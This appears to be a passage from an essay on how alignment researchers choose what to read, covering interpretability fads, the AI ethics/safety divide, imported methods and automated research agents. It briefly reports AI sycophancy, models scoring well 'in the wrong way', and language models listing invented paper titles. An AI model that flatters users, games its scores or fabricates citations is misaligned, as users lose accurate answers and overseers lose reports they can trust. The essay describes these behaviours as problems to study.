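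A beginner reading at Keshav's pace would need about 34 hours to take all six outputs on the mathematical theory of agents through three passes, and about 320 hours for the 57 on attacking models. The mathematics would probably take longer than Keshav's estimate, but a newcomer could still read a year's work in the smaller programme closely.

Kosoy, who works on the learning-theoretic agenda, advised thinking for longer before reading when a problem is obscure or recent. This suits the first two rows of the table much better than the last two. If someone invents a new way to attack a language model without checking the literature, any of over a hundred people may already have tried it. In a programme with three researchers, duplication is less likely and easy to check for by asking one of them.

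The case for wide reading also varies with how fast a field moves. Teodoridis and colleagues found that generalists did better in slow-moving areas of mathematics and specialists in fast-moving ones. If the same holds in alignment, researchers in the busiest experimental areas should spend more time on their own subject. The small theoretical programmes may have more to gain from outside ideas, though their slow feedback makes it harder to tell whether an imported idea works.

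### Fads

Nanda's 2025 guide for beginners describes another way in which reading can mislead newcomers. Mechanistic interpretability, he writes, has fads, lines of research that are popular for a year or so, make some progress, run into limitations and then lose most of their followers. Newcomers catching up on the literature often don't realise that the field has moved on. He names three:

- Interpreting small models trained on artificial tasks such as modular arithmetic, including his own earlier work. Researchers established that such models are sometimes interpretable, but he doubts that more specific findings will carry over to real models.
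- Finding the parts of a network responsible for a narrow task. Once researchers had found them, there was often no obvious next step.
- Making small improvements to sparse autoencoders, tools for breaking a network's internal activity into simpler parts. Nanda had worked on some of these papers too, and he admits that calling this a fad is more controversial.

Nanda's own recommendations soon became dated. In the annotated list, written the year before, he called sparse autoencoders one of the most promising tools in the subfield, though he warned that best practices might look very different in a year or two. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, he describes how his team has since moved from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to work that it can test on practical tasks.

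This is one researcher's judgement of one subfield, and other researchers may still get good results from directions he has given up. But it points to a risk in Casper's advice to read 50 papers in a niche at about one a day. If a fad lasts a year, a reader who spends two months on it and then starts a project may finish after most of the interest has gone. Spending a few minutes beforehand looking for recent criticism of the niche could reduce this risk.

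An older paper can still explain a method well, even if it is a poor guide to which projects are worth starting. Nanda told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that he had become "a big convert to probes", a technique that is about a decade old. Probes are simple classifiers trained on a network's internal activity to detect, for instance, whether a user is trying to build a weapon.

### The literature next door

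AI ethics, which studies harms such as biased decisions and a lack of accountability for them, shares several problems with AI safety. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared 1,775 papers from two ethics conferences with 1,780 safety papers. No peer-reviewed conference covers only AI safety, so they added work from 35 laboratories and individual researchers to the safety collection. Researchers in both fields worried about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance.

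They then had a language model score how much each paper engaged with the other field and how much it combined the two fields' ideas. They classed 95.4% of the papers as disengaged and only 59 papers as constructive attempts to bridge the two fields. A passing citation didn't count as engagement, so the disengaged papers may include some that cite the other field.

Researchers also tend to collaborate within their own field. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, examined 6,442 papers from 12 conferences and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within safety or within ethics. That figure probably overstates the separation, because it appears to leave out everyone who had published in both fields, who made up 51% of the authors in the network. Leaving them out gives exactly 83.1% when calculated from the paper's figures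 for each field (73.5% for safety and 68.2% for ethics).

Roytburg and Miller also found that the best-connected 5% of authors lay on 88.1% of the shortest routes between the two fields. They take this as a sign that the connection is fragile, but the figure was still 86.4% when they shuffled the labels "safety" and "ethics" at random among the authors. Most academic networks depend on a few prolific people, so this finding is weaker than it sounds. Better evidence of a gap is that only 16.9% of pairs of one safety and one ethics author were within five co-authorship steps of each other, compared with 21.5% after shuffling. The study leaves out preprints, where much safety work appears.

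AI ethics is a sensible place to start for an alignment researcher who wants to read more widely. Lane and colleagues found that scientists learned most from people whose interests partly overlapped with their own, and AI ethics has roughly that much overlap with alignment. For example, Roytburg and Miller suggest that methods for involving the public in design could help specify the "human values" that safety researchers want AI to follow. FAccT, one of the two ethics conferences, had published 942 papers by mid-2025, so scanning all its abstracts would take about 31 hours.

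The gap doesn't prove that reading across it would be useful. Researchers on each side ignore some of the other side's papers because those papers wouldn't help them. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also see a benefit in some separation, since two communities that don't share assumptions can pursue independent lines of inquiry, but they warn that researchers in fields with little contact can end up rediscovering each other's concepts.

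### Three imported ideas

Wentworth argues that progress will come from knowledge the rest of the field lacks. Several ideas in alignment have already come from other fields, and the careers of the people who brought them in partly show how they knew about them.

In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a person judges the result. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this in 2018, hoping that a true claim would be easier to defend than a false one. They drew on interactive proofs, in which a verifier with little computing power questions a far more powerful prover.

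Suppose two debaters agree on the starting point of a 1,024-step calculation but disagree about the answer. The judge asks both for the halfway result. If their results differ, the judge looks for the error in the first half, and otherwise in the second. After ten such questions, one step is left, and the judge can check it without following the other 1,023.

Christiano had done graduate work in theoretical computer science, where interactive proofs are standard material, so his earlier deep training is the most likely source of the link.

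**Sparse autoencoders.** These treat a network's internal activity x as a sum of a few patterns from a large dictionary:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each d is a pattern, each f is how strongly its pattern is present, and b is a constant. Training penalises the error in reconstructing x and the total size of the f values, and the second penalty pushes most of those values to zero. Researchers hope that each remaining pattern stands for something a person can recognise, such as text in French.

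In 1996 the neuroscientists Bruno Olshausen and David Field used the same principle, called sparse coding, to explain how cells in the visual cortex respond to images. Olshausen co-authored a 2021 paper that applied sparse coding to language models. Trenton Bricken, the first author of the 2023 Anthropic paper that made the method popular in alignment, had worked in computational neuroscience. Training and collaboration probably both helped bring the method into alignment research.

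**Causal mediation analysis.** Statisticians use this to ask how a cause produces its effect, for instance whether a drug prevents heart attacks by lowering blood pressure. In a neural network, researchers can change the intermediate step directly. Nanda's example uses two prompts, "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" and "Babe Ruth plays the sport of". Researchers run both, copy one component's activity from the Jordan run into the Ruth run, and measure:

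effect = output with the copied activity − original output

If the network now gives basketball a higher probability than before, that component carries some of the information about which sport the person plays. The two prompts are otherwise alike, so the comparison cancels out general information such as the fact that the sentence is about sport.

Jesse Vig and colleagues used mediation analysis in 2020 to study gender bias in language models. One co-author, Daniel Nevo, is a statistician who specialises in causal inference, so the team didn't have to rely on a skimmed paper to apply the method correctly. A collaborator may well have made the connection between the method and language models.

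In each case, someone on the team or close to the work already knew the source field well. This fits Shi and Evans's evidence about outsiders better than the idea that a researcher finds a new tool in an abstract. But careers and author lists are weaker evidence than a first-hand account of how an idea began. Any of these people could have noticed the connection while browsing, and Dunbar found that scientists often forget where their analogies came from.

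Three successes chosen in hindsight also can't give a success rate. Calculating one would require a list of the ideas researchers tried to import, including those that failed, and how the researchers found each one. Arb Research keeps a "graveyard" of inactive work, but its 2025 edition has only two entries and doesn't include their origins.

### Digests and tools made for alignment

Alignment researchers have long helped each other decide what to read. Rohin Shah's Alignment Newsletter, which began in 2018, summarised new papers and posts and added opinions on them. Kirchner and colleagues included its summaries in their collection.

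In his annotated list, Nanda goes further and sorts the parts of a paper by how closely to read them. For one classic paper on how language models work, he tells readers to study the overview and the section on a copying mechanism closely, and to skip the material on eigenvalues because it takes the most effort for the least insight. He thinks reading his notes may be about as useful as skimming the papers. His advice could help beginners most, since they find it hardest to judge which sections matter. But beginners who follow it also take on his preferences, and he openly recommends a lot of his own work.

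Experts use such digests too. Arb Research drew on link collections by four people when it compiled its review, but this is not evidence that the digests lead to better research. If many people rely on the same four collections, they may all miss the same papers.

Kirchner and colleagues later trained a classifier to recognise alignment articles, and it found relevant ones missing from their original collection. In *AI Alignment Literature* (2022), a volunteer describes a plan to make a large dataset of alignment research searchable, partly because newcomers found the field hard to survey.

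Arb Research's experience suggests that these tools still needed a lot of checking in 2025. The team used language models to filter candidate links and sort them by topic, but the models systematically left things out. People eventually reviewed and reclassified every link that had passed a deliberately lenient filter. The team also had a model reorganise its list of topics, but the results were poor.

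The team had asked 50 researchers for a quick check, but some errors still got through. A reader from one of the organisations in the review pointed out that three of its papers were listed under invented titles, although the links led to real work. A fourth entry, a supposed critique, had neither a real title nor a working link. Readers who clicked the links for the first three could still find the papers, but anyone who only read the list would have got a false idea of what the organisation had done.

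Researchers can more easily test whether a literature review improves alignment research on AI agents than on people. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes a team of five agents that looked for ways to reduce sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Without a literature review, the team's score, as a share of the possible improvement, fell from 29.4% to 20.7%. It fell from 23.3% to 17.1% when the agents couldn't read each other's results, and it did not detectably change when they had no internet access.

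Each condition was a single run, so these gaps could be partly luck. If they hold up, they favour reading over working in isolation, at least on a known problem with a clear score. They are weaker evidence about scanning, because the agents reviewed work on sycophancy to answer a question they already had.

### If time is short

The leaders of several AI companies expect AI to take over AI research soon. Arb Research lists their stated dates for full automation, which run from mid-2027 to 2035. If these dates are even roughly right, alignment researchers have less time to benefit from what they read.

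The risk that research will become outdated before it is useful favours close work on known problems, because wide reading often takes a long time to produce useful ideas. Hastings needed five years to find a use for CycleGAN, and Lin and colleagues found that unusual papers tend to gain recognition slowly. Suppose a piece of research has a 20% chance of becoming outdated each year. An idea that takes one year to become useful then has an 80% chance of being ready in time, and one that takes five years has a 33% chance. The slower idea would have to be about 2.4 times as valuable to be worth the same effort.

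The opposing argument is that a researcher who doesn't have years to train in another field may need only a skim to find a method that already works there. A collaborator or a language model can then help apply it. If the standard approaches to a problem are inadequate, working on them more closely won't help, however urgent the problem is. Someone who has only a few years also loses more by spending one of them on a fad.

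The experiments with automated researchers weaken the case for close work on some known problems. Within hours, the agents outperformed the best human idea on every alignment failure that people had also worked on. In another test, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours trying more than 50 ways to fix alignment failures in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a model slightly more capable than Sonnet 5. The early version's alignment scores came close to those of the released version, which had gone through extensive alignment training.

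The agents worked on well-understood failures that they could measure. A researcher who spends months on such a problem may be doing work that a model will soon do in a weekend. Close study still seems worthwhile where nobody has a reliable score, because someone has to work out what counts as success and notice when a model has got a high score in the wrong way. Wide reading could help researchers find these problems, but models are also getting better at scanning the literature, so short timelines don't clearly favour people who skim either.

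The choice also depends on how soon a researcher could use what they learn. Reading 20 abstracts from a neighbouring field takes 40 minutes, so the researcher loses little even if AI automates the research next year. Taking two years of courses in statistical mechanics risks much more time and relies on automation coming later, although deep training of that kind probably lay behind at least one of the three imported ideas.
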